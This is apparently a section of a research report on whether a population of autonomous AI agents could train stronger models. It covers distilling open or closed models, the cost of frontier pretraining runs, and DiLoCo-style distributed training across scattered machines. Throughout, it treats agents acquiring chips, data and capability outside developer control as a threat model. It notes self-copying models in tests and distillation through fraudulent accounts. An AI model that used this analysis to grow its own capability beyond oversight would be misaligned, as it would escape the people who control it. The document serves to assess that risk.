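In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model, R1, along with smaller models trained on R1's outputs. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained the smaller models on about 800,000 written examples, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates at around 4 billion tokens. (Epoch AI says the smaller models had access to R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes fine-tuning on written samples.) In the table, AIME and MATH are tests of competition mathematics, and GPQA is a test of graduate-level science.

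| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's performance on these tests with about a twentieth of the weights. Training a model of that size on 4 billion tokens, in one pass, would take about 530 hours on an H100 and cost roughly $1,600 at the November 2026 price. If the teacher's tokens cost $2 per million, generating the examples would add $8,000, for a total of about $9,600, which a small population of agents could afford.

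Far less data can be enough for a single skill. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about $20 worth of computing. The fine-tuning, together with a technique that makes the model reason for longer before answering, raised its score on a 30-problem AIME test from 8 to 17. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so most of the knowledge needed must already have been in the model.

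The best comparison of methods comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Alibaba started with an 8-billion-weight student that scored 55% on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the student's score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. At the H100's November price, reinforcement learning would cost about $53,000 and distillation about $5,300. Distillation had this advantage only because Alibaba already had a stronger model to use as the teacher.

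*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) found the same condition in models with up to 12.6 billion weights. If a teacher is already available, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of computation that grows with the size of the student. If the teacher must be trained first and only one student is wanted, ordinary training is generally better. The first case applies to agents that use somebody else's model as the teacher.

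### Where the gains stop

A student model's size limits how much it can learn from its teacher. In the R1 results, the 1.5-billion-weight student kept 86% of its teacher's MATH score but only 36% of its AIME score. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it across a broad range of skills. If a population distilled a trillion-weight model into one small enough to run on television boxes, the smaller model would probably be much worse.

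The teacher's ability also limits distillation. The divergence is smallest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so the training doesn't reward it for doing better. A student can still overtake its teacher through reinforcement learning afterwards, since a checker rewards any correct answer. A model can also act as its own teacher if the teaching copy has extra information. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* describes one method in which the teaching copy also sees the feedback from running the student's code. Agents could improve this way without a stronger model, but they would again need tasks with reliable feedback.

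Gains on a test may also fail to carry over to other work. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. The models learned to imitate ChatGPT's style but didn't gain most of its knowledge. Human raters found their answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data didn't cover well.

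Student models have improved a great deal since then, partly because they start from better models and learn from written-out reasoning as well as answers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own research, distillation from a frontier model could help a student gain dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the examples contained little about those subjects. This is evidence that the 2023 result is not a general rule. But an agent that has to deal with strangers, banks and unfamiliar software needs broad knowledge, and Epoch AI notes that small distilled models still tend to do worse on tests of factual recall.

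Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation makes training several times more efficient across a wide range of skills. It doubts that this is enough for a company with a tenth of a leading laboratory's computing power to catch up. A population of agents with a thousand H100s would have less than a thousandth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### Distillation of closed models

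Companies have tried distillation at a scale that no population of agents could match today. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, Anthropic reported much larger numbers.

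| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the same broad accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which says six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and exchange counts don't show how much the exchanges improved the resulting models. Some exchanges also served other purposes, such as grading answers.

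Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax collected about 100 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. On the same assumption, Alibaba would have collected 1.5 trillion. DeepSeek's small distilled models needed only 4 billion, so agents would need far less data than MiniMax or Alibaba collected to improve a model that runs on one chip. Anthropic also found that distillation could significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

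A population that tried to distill a developer's model itself would depend on accounts that the developer can close. It also couldn't distill a model it can't access. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which isn't available to the general public.

Agents may benefit more from other people's distillation than from their own. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's outputs to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The first two series include the open-weight models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests. If Anthropic is right, anyone who downloads those weights already gets some of a closed model's ability, and Alibaba has paid for the training.

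### Dependence on other people's releases

A population that upgrades this way can stay within months of the frontier at very little cost, but only while companies keep publishing strong models. Several have changed their policies. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024. By early 2026 the company reportedly planned to release its next model with closed weights, then said it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. The Chinese company Baidu switched to publishing weights after DeepSeek's success with R1.

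Governments could also restrict releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not remove copies that people had already downloaded, so agents would keep the last good release and whatever they could add by fine-tuning and practice, but they would lose the large, free improvements that come with each new generation. An American ban alone might not stop those improvements, because the best open-weight model in December 2026 was Chinese.

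## What it takes to train a frontier model from scratch

Agents that could train a frontier model from scratch would not depend on other people's releases. Renting the chips for one large run would cost roughly $200 million, and the research needed to decide what to run usually costs several times more.

### The cost of one run

The rule of thumb for pretraining, six FLOP per weight per token, gives

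*C* = 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of FLOP, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Two of the six FLOP process the token, as in inference, and the other four or so work out how the weight should change. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI gets the same figure from the same two inputs.

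Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these models *N* counts only the weights used. A model that uses 400 billion weights per token would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 42 trillion tokens. Laws in California and New York both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

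An H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training, is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Engineers call the fraction they reach utilisation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes 40%, which is a common assumption. At that rate, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. This much computing costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $207 million at the November 2026 price of $2.95.

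Forty per cent may be optimistic for an inexperienced team. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. They assume less for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating text. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured 35.7% on H100s for ordinary models and 22.0% for models divided into 32 "experts", only some of which process each token. Those models were far smaller than frontier models, and a large developer would tune its software much more carefully.

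An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the cost if utilisation and the quality of the model stayed the same. But 8-bit arithmetic rounds numbers more coarsely, which can make training unstable. In Denain and Wu's sample, only one model's developer had said that it trained in 8 bits.

Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at the same precision, but in late November it cost 3.2 times as much to rent. Agents that switched to it would need fewer chips but pay more.

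| Chip and arithmetic | Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips for 100 days | Rent at November 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 70 million | 29,000 | $207 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 22% | 128 million | 53,000 | $377 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | 35 million | 14,600 | $104 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | 31 million | 12,900 | $294 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 40% | 15 million | 6,400 | $147 million |

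Prices also vary a lot between sellers. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses Amazon's rate of $14.21 an hour for a B200, at which the 16-bit run would cost $438 million. Later chips favour 8-bit training even more. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov says Nvidia's Rubin chip is 4.4 times as fast in 8 bits as in 16.

A population limited to 1,000 H100s would need eight years for the standard 16-bit run. With 3,000, it would need two years and eight months, and the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

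### What developers have paid

Early forecasts of training costs were too high. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said training GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million. It also reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted in 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024, with perhaps a $10 billion model by 2025.

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that the cost of the final training run for the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would have passed $1 billion by 2027. Growth since then seems to have been a bit slower. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg), which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, finds that the most expensive known run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, equivalent to doubling every year. That run's cost was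 still in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

These estimates include only electricity and the wear on the hardware during the run. When Cottier and colleagues used cloud rental prices instead, the costs were about twice as high on average. Agents that rent hardware would pay closer to the higher figure.

The best-documented large runs are from 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of $490 million. That is 3.5 times the chip-hours of the 10²⁶ run above. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months to train GPT-4.5.

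Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 and probably took less computation to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods for teaching models to reason. In its rough illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use these methods to get the same performance while cutting pretraining to $20 million and leaving post-training spending unchanged. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary, because developers would scale up post-training until it too became expensive.

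### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the saving had lasted longer than outsiders thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was a response to OpenAI's proposal for common limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many of them had used considerably less. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the totals include post-training.

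When a developer publishes neither the size of a model nor the amount of training data, Epoch AI often has to estimate the training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also projected from past growth that there would be about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

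Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than larger training runs. Part of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in early 2025. The Claude models that advanced the frontier a year later are far more capable, though they took less than a quarter as much compute.

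This makes training from scratch look much more affordable. If a frontier model needs only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the run would take 8,800 H100s for 100 days and cost $62 million at the November price. Criminals have stolen more than that in single cryptocurrency thefts. A population with a thousand H100s could finish the run in about two years and five months. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run.

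But "most" models may exclude the strongest ones. Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute without contradicting the disclosure, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.

The low totals also depend on knowing Anthropic's methods. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 cut the computation needed to about a third, so a developer using them could match Fable 5 with 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, a developer who didn't know the methods would pay about $620 million for the run instead of $207 million.

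Anthropic treats its methods as valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. A population of agents would lack these details too, and it couldn't learn them by hiring Anthropic's former staff as easily as other developers could.

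### The research behind the final run

Kaplan also says that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need it to run experiments, generate synthetic data and do reinforcement learning, and a finished model's FLOP count leaves out most of this computation.

Denain and Wu estimate how much three companies spent on all their computing for research and development, and what share of that went to the final training runs that produced released models.

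| Company and period | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI's total is an estimate based on leaked figures. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research computing for 2024. Even without that adjustment, final runs would have been only 12% of the total. The two Chinese companies' totals are more reliable because they published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, though Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of each run.

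The other 77% to 90% goes to experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, and models that the companies never release, and some of it is wasted. *LinMix* (2026), a small study of how to choose a mixture of training data, gives an unusually open account of this kind of work. It trained thousands of very small models to predict which data would suit a larger one. The project used about 51,000 chip-hours, 30 times as many as any one of its largest runs, and a third of the total went on preliminary work and failed jobs. The ratio doesn't carry over to a company building a product, because this was a research project, but anyone who has to find out what works will also use compute on experiments and failed jobs.

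If final training took the same share of the agents' computing budget as it did of OpenAI's in 2024, a final run costing $207 million would mean a total computing bill of about $2.2 billion. At MiniMax's share, the bill would be about $920 million, but that share includes a video model and falls to about 12% without it. A population of agents that wanted only one model might spend less, since each company's research covered several products.

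Data adds to this cost. Agents can download a lot of web text, but they have to filter it and remove duplicates. Training a model on 42 trillion tokens also takes more good text than the public web is likely to supply. Agents could fill some of the gap with synthetic text, though it is much harder to know which synthetic text will help than to pay for it. Generating a trillion tokens with an open-weight model would cost about $640,000 at the higher of Ornn's two rates, which is small compared with the cost of the training run.

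Reinforcement learning needs training environments, which consist of tasks for the model to attempt and programs that score the results. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心, and a mistake in one can train the model to earn points without doing the task. In 2025, Epoch AI considered the supply of good environments one of the main limits on how fast developers could scale up post-training.

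Cottier and colleagues found that pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Hardware made up 47% to 67% and energy 2% to 6%. These figures are from 2024, before AI models wrote most of the code at leading laboratories.

### How much a follower can skip

A follower can often copy what OpenAI had to discover for itself. Denain and Wu list several ways: ideas spread through papers and rumours, a follower can train on a frontier model's outputs or study its behaviour for clues, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough. Open weights also reveal a model's design, though not the data behind it. A follower should therefore be able to spend less on exploration and a larger share on final runs.

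MiniMax's ratio fits this prediction and Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu think the data can't settle whether the prediction is right, because they cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

The size of the two budgets is more informative than the ratios. At $2 an hour, MiniMax's $141 million would rent about 8,000 H100s for a year, and Z.ai's $216 million about 12,000. On these budgets, both companies produced useful and widely known models, though not the best ones. This is good evidence that a follower can get fairly close to the frontier for hundreds of millions of dollars rather than billions. But both companies also had experienced staff, and Anthropic accuses MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale.

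Copying works less well for methods whose value appears only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. One H100 can do a 10²⁰ run in about three days, but a thousand H100s would need nearly ten months for a 10²⁵ run. Davidson doubts that this would slow the large AI companies much, because they probably measure progress at large scale every few months. Agents with a thousand chips couldn't do that. They would have to trust published results or commit most of their money to a design they had tested only on small models.

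In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public models. If agents spent 100 days and hundreds of millions of dollars training a model to match today's frontier, somebody else would probably be giving away a comparable model by the time they finished. Training from scratch makes sense for them only if the free releases stop or if they want to overtake the laboratories. Overtaking requires methods that nobody has published, so the agents would also have to pay for the experiments needed to find them, which followers can skip.

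### Which costs AI labour could replace

A population of agents has plenty of workers, and AI already does much of the engineering in AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two to three days.

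In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude Mythos Preview also sped up the code for training a small model about 52-fold. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold. The starting code leaves plenty of room for improvement, so agents couldn't necessarily cut the cost of a frontier run by as much. But the result suggests that agents with a model this good could do much of the work that developers now pay engineers to do.

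AI is less reliable at deciding what to try. In another Anthropic project, a team of Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem, designed all the experiments and did far better than two human researchers, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Relying on a method that works only on small models could ruin an expensive final run.

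All of these examples involve frontier models. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* gives some idea of what a modest agent can do. It had models propose changes to the training of other models and tested the proposals. On one set of tasks, the average proposal from Qwen3.8-27B made the results worse, but the best of its four proposals improved them slightly more than the best of four from GPT-6-sol, a much stronger model. So a weak agent can have good ideas, but it needs chips to test them along with the bad ones and find out which are which.

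How far extra labour can make up for missing chips depends on how the two combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

progress = *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45,

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. If *L* rises a hundredfold and *K* stays the same, progress becomes about 13 times faster. To make up for having a thousandth of a laboratory's computing power for experiments, agents would need about 285 times as much labour.

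A population that can copy itself still needs chips to run the copies. If labour is proportional to the number of chips that run the agents, doubling both *L* and *K* takes twice as many chips and doubles progress. On this model, a population with a thousandth of a laboratory's research chips, divided in the same way, would discover new methods at a thousandth of the speed, even if its agents were as good as the laboratory's. Nobody has tested the formula at such extremes.

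Tadepalli's result also suggests that labour only partly explains fast progress. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share at less than half, after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have had reason to buy as its researchers became more productive.

Agents could do their own engineering, write most of their own training environments and save on salaries. They would still have to rent chips for the final training run and the experiments before it. The agents doing the research also need chips to run on, so assigning more of them leaves fewer chips for the experiments and the final run.

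## Training across scattered machines

A population that can't rent 29,000 chips in one building might still find them a few dozen at a time in hundreds of places. Distributed training lets these machines train one model together over ordinary internet links. Since 2023, researchers have cut the amount of data the machines must exchange by a factor of thousands. The largest public run of this kind used about 0.5% as much computation as a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

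### Why training needs fast links

The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a complete copy of the model and processes part of each batch of text. Each machine uses its part to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change. The machines then average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and start on the next batch. They have to exchange one number per weight for each batch, and training takes hundreds of thousands of batches.

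The purpose-built links in data centres carry hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits a second, or 0.0075 gigabytes.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections without changing the method. The model has 671 billion weights, and each number in the gradient takes 32 bits. Every machine must send its gradient and receive the average, so one update takes

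2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. In batches of 63 million, that makes about 235,000 updates, or roughly 5,000 years of data transfer. (The example also assumes that a home computer could hold the whole model, which no ordinary one can.)

Every machine also has to wait for the slowest. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta owned its machines and could replace faulty ones. Scattered machines would probably fail more often, and some would disappear for good.

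### DiLoCo, step by step

The biggest change is to synchronise less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method on which most later work builds. Its name is short for "distributed low-communication", and it works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many local steps, perhaps 500, without contacting the others.
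3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends out the difference.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. An outer step uses the average to update the shared model, and every site starts the next round from the result.

If θ is the shared model's weights at the start of a round, θₘ is site *m*'s weights after its local steps, and there are *M* sites, the average difference is

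Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ − θₘ).

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites finish with 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting that average from the starting weight would give 0.92. DiLoCo's outer step also has momentum, so it carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. If the weight has been falling for several rounds, momentum pushes it down further. Douillard and colleagues found that using momentum worked much better than plain averaging.

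DiLoCo trained a model of 150 million weights on eight workers, synchronising every 500 steps, and reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computation. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse.

In Epoch AI's example, synchronising every 500 steps would cut the transfer time from 5,000 years to about ten.

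### Sending less data

Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) divided the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. It rounded each of these to 2 bits and used another 12 bits to record its position. Each block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

Each site records what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's differences, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually becomes large enough to send.

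This much compression, with 500 local steps between synchronisations, would cut the 5,000 years to about a month. That is optimistic, because Lidin and colleagues synchronised every 30 steps, and at that rate the transfers would take more than a year. No public run has tried either setting on a model as large as DeepSeek-V3.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting. Google has since removed most of the remaining waiting. In Douillard, Rush and colleagues' *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program merges updates from whichever sites have reported, without waiting for the rest. The researchers simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. Split into eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with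 58% for ordinary training that could adjust to failures. The method also matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights.

This would suit a population of agents that keeps losing machines. But Google's eight groups were large, well-run blocks of its own chips, while the agents' sites would be smaller, more numerous and less reliable.

### Splitting the model between sites

DiLoCo normally requires each site to hold a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per weight, training a 72-billion-weight model takes about 1,150 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why Lidin and colleagues asked each contributor for at least eight B200s. At the late-November price, eight B200s cost $76 an hour per site.

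Pipeline parallelism avoids this by putting different layers of the model on different machines. The first machine runs the text through its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next. Corrections come back in the opposite direction. Each machine needs only enough memory for its own layers, but it has to exchange data at every step. These exchanges slow larger models proportionally less. As Epoch AI explains, doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data to send but quadruples the computation, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

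Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-weight model that the company Macrocosmos split into 16 stages. Each stage ran on three A100 chips, for a total of 48 chips across five American data centres. Compression cut the activations passed between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2 megabytes. The chips trained the model about 65% as fast as they would have in one place with fast links. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days to save money, so it is evidence about training speed but not about the quality of a finished model.

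Avraham and colleagues, at the company Pluralis, ran a longer test, training an 8.6-billion-weight model for 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards and internet connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run was 63% as efficient as an H100 cluster, and the model was nearly as good as one trained in the ordinary way. Pluralis had earlier used more than 1,700 consumer cards to train a 7.5-billion-weight model.

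These runs show that home computers can train a small model together, even though their connections are slow and they tend to drop offline. However, their owners had chosen to take part and had installed the software themselves. The 40-day run also used only 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. At that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 400 years.

### What scattering costs

Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this on models of different sizes. At 2.4 billion weights, training on eight sites left the model with a 1.1% higher loss, or prediction error, than ordinary training. Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so making up even 1% takes much more computation.

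From these results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight takes about 1.5 times as much computation for the same performance. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for *M* sites is

1.5^(log₈ *M*).

Ten thousand is about 8^4.43, so training across 10,000 sites would need 1.5^4.43 times as much computation as training at one site, or about six times as much. The table applies the same formula to the 10²⁶ FLOP run, which would take 100 days and cost $207 million on 29,000 H100s in one place.

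| Sites | H100s per site | Computation needed | Length of run | Rent at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,000 | 1 × | 100 days | $207 million |
| 8 | 3,600 | 1.5 × | 150 days | $310 million |
| 64 | 450 | 2.3 × | 225 days | $466 million |
| 450 | 64 | 3.3 × | 330 days | $680 million |
| 3,600 | 8 | 4.9 × | 490 days | $1.0 billion |

Scattering the chips makes them easier to obtain, since the agents don't have to outbid a laboratory for one large block. But it makes the run longer and more expensive. At 450 sites, the agents would pay more than three times as much and have to keep the sites running for 11 months.

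The true penalty could be lower, because it shrinks as models grow. Training across eight sites raised the loss by 3.9% for a model with 35 million weights, but by 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. At 10 billion weights, Charles and colleagues found that training across four sites did 0.29% worse than ordinary training, and training across two did slightly better. A frontier model would be much larger than any of these.

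Other evidence suggests that adding sites may bring little benefit. When Douillard and colleagues went from eight workers to 64 in one of the 2023 tests, using eight times as much computation, perplexity improved only from 15.08 to 14.95. The formula also leaves out time lost to slow links and failures. Going from eight sites to thousands is a huge extrapolation, so the factor of six is a rough guess.

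*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that the hardware for a distributed run would cost $31 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $3.8 billion at 10²⁶.

### The largest runs so far

The table lists the main public attempts to pretrain a model over the internet, with FLOP calculated from the number of weights and tokens.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | How many times larger 10²⁶ FLOP is |
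|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 1,700 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 350 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 210 |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 150,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 3,900 |

No later public run appears to have used more computation than Covenant-72B. Orion-100B has more weights, but Macrocosmos trained it on only a thousandth as much text.

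At least 70 people or groups contributed to the Covenant-72B run, and each update used work from up to 20 sites. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time training. The figure for INTELLECT-1 was about 82%, although its model was much smaller.

Sharing updates over ordinary internet links may take longer than the 70 seconds. Each update was about 2 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues give each node's download limit as 500 megabits a second, and at that speed fetching 19 other sites' updates would take about ten minutes. That limit may have applied to each of a site's eight chips, in which case a site needed a connection of around 4 gigabits a second.

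The run's batch sizes and round times imply that it took about 80 days. Renting the chips whose work counted would cost roughly $2.5 million at the November 2026 price. A fairly successful population of agents could afford that, but it could download much better models than Covenant-72B for free. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. Clark's newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

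A population that controlled its own machines would have an advantage over these projects because it could skip some of the checks on contributed work. Lidin and colleagues let strangers contribute, so they had to check updates for copied or faulty work and choose which to use. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes such community projects from runs in which one party coordinates all the sites, and the population would be closer to the second kind.

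### Whether anyone could gather enough machines

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that distributed training at frontier scale was technically feasible, but that independent developers were unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade. At the time, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as training Grok 4.

Epoch AI found that the computation used in these runs had risen about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, the runs would catch up with frontier training in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that the faster rate could last that long, because someone would have to supply all the machines.

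Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers, gives one indication of how much computing power volunteers can supply. At its peak, its roughly 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors together performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Over 100 days that makes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 44 times the Covenant-72B run but only a fifth of 10²⁶. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training are very different kinds of work, so the total doesn't carry over directly. It also leaves out any efficiency lost by spreading the training over so many machines.

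Epoch AI also made a comparison that allows for more growth, with Bitcoin, whose network has about $30 billion worth of equipment. That much money would pay for a data centre large enough for a frontier training run. But Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train language models, and their owners bought them because mining was profitable. From the two comparisons, Epoch AI judged that distributed networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

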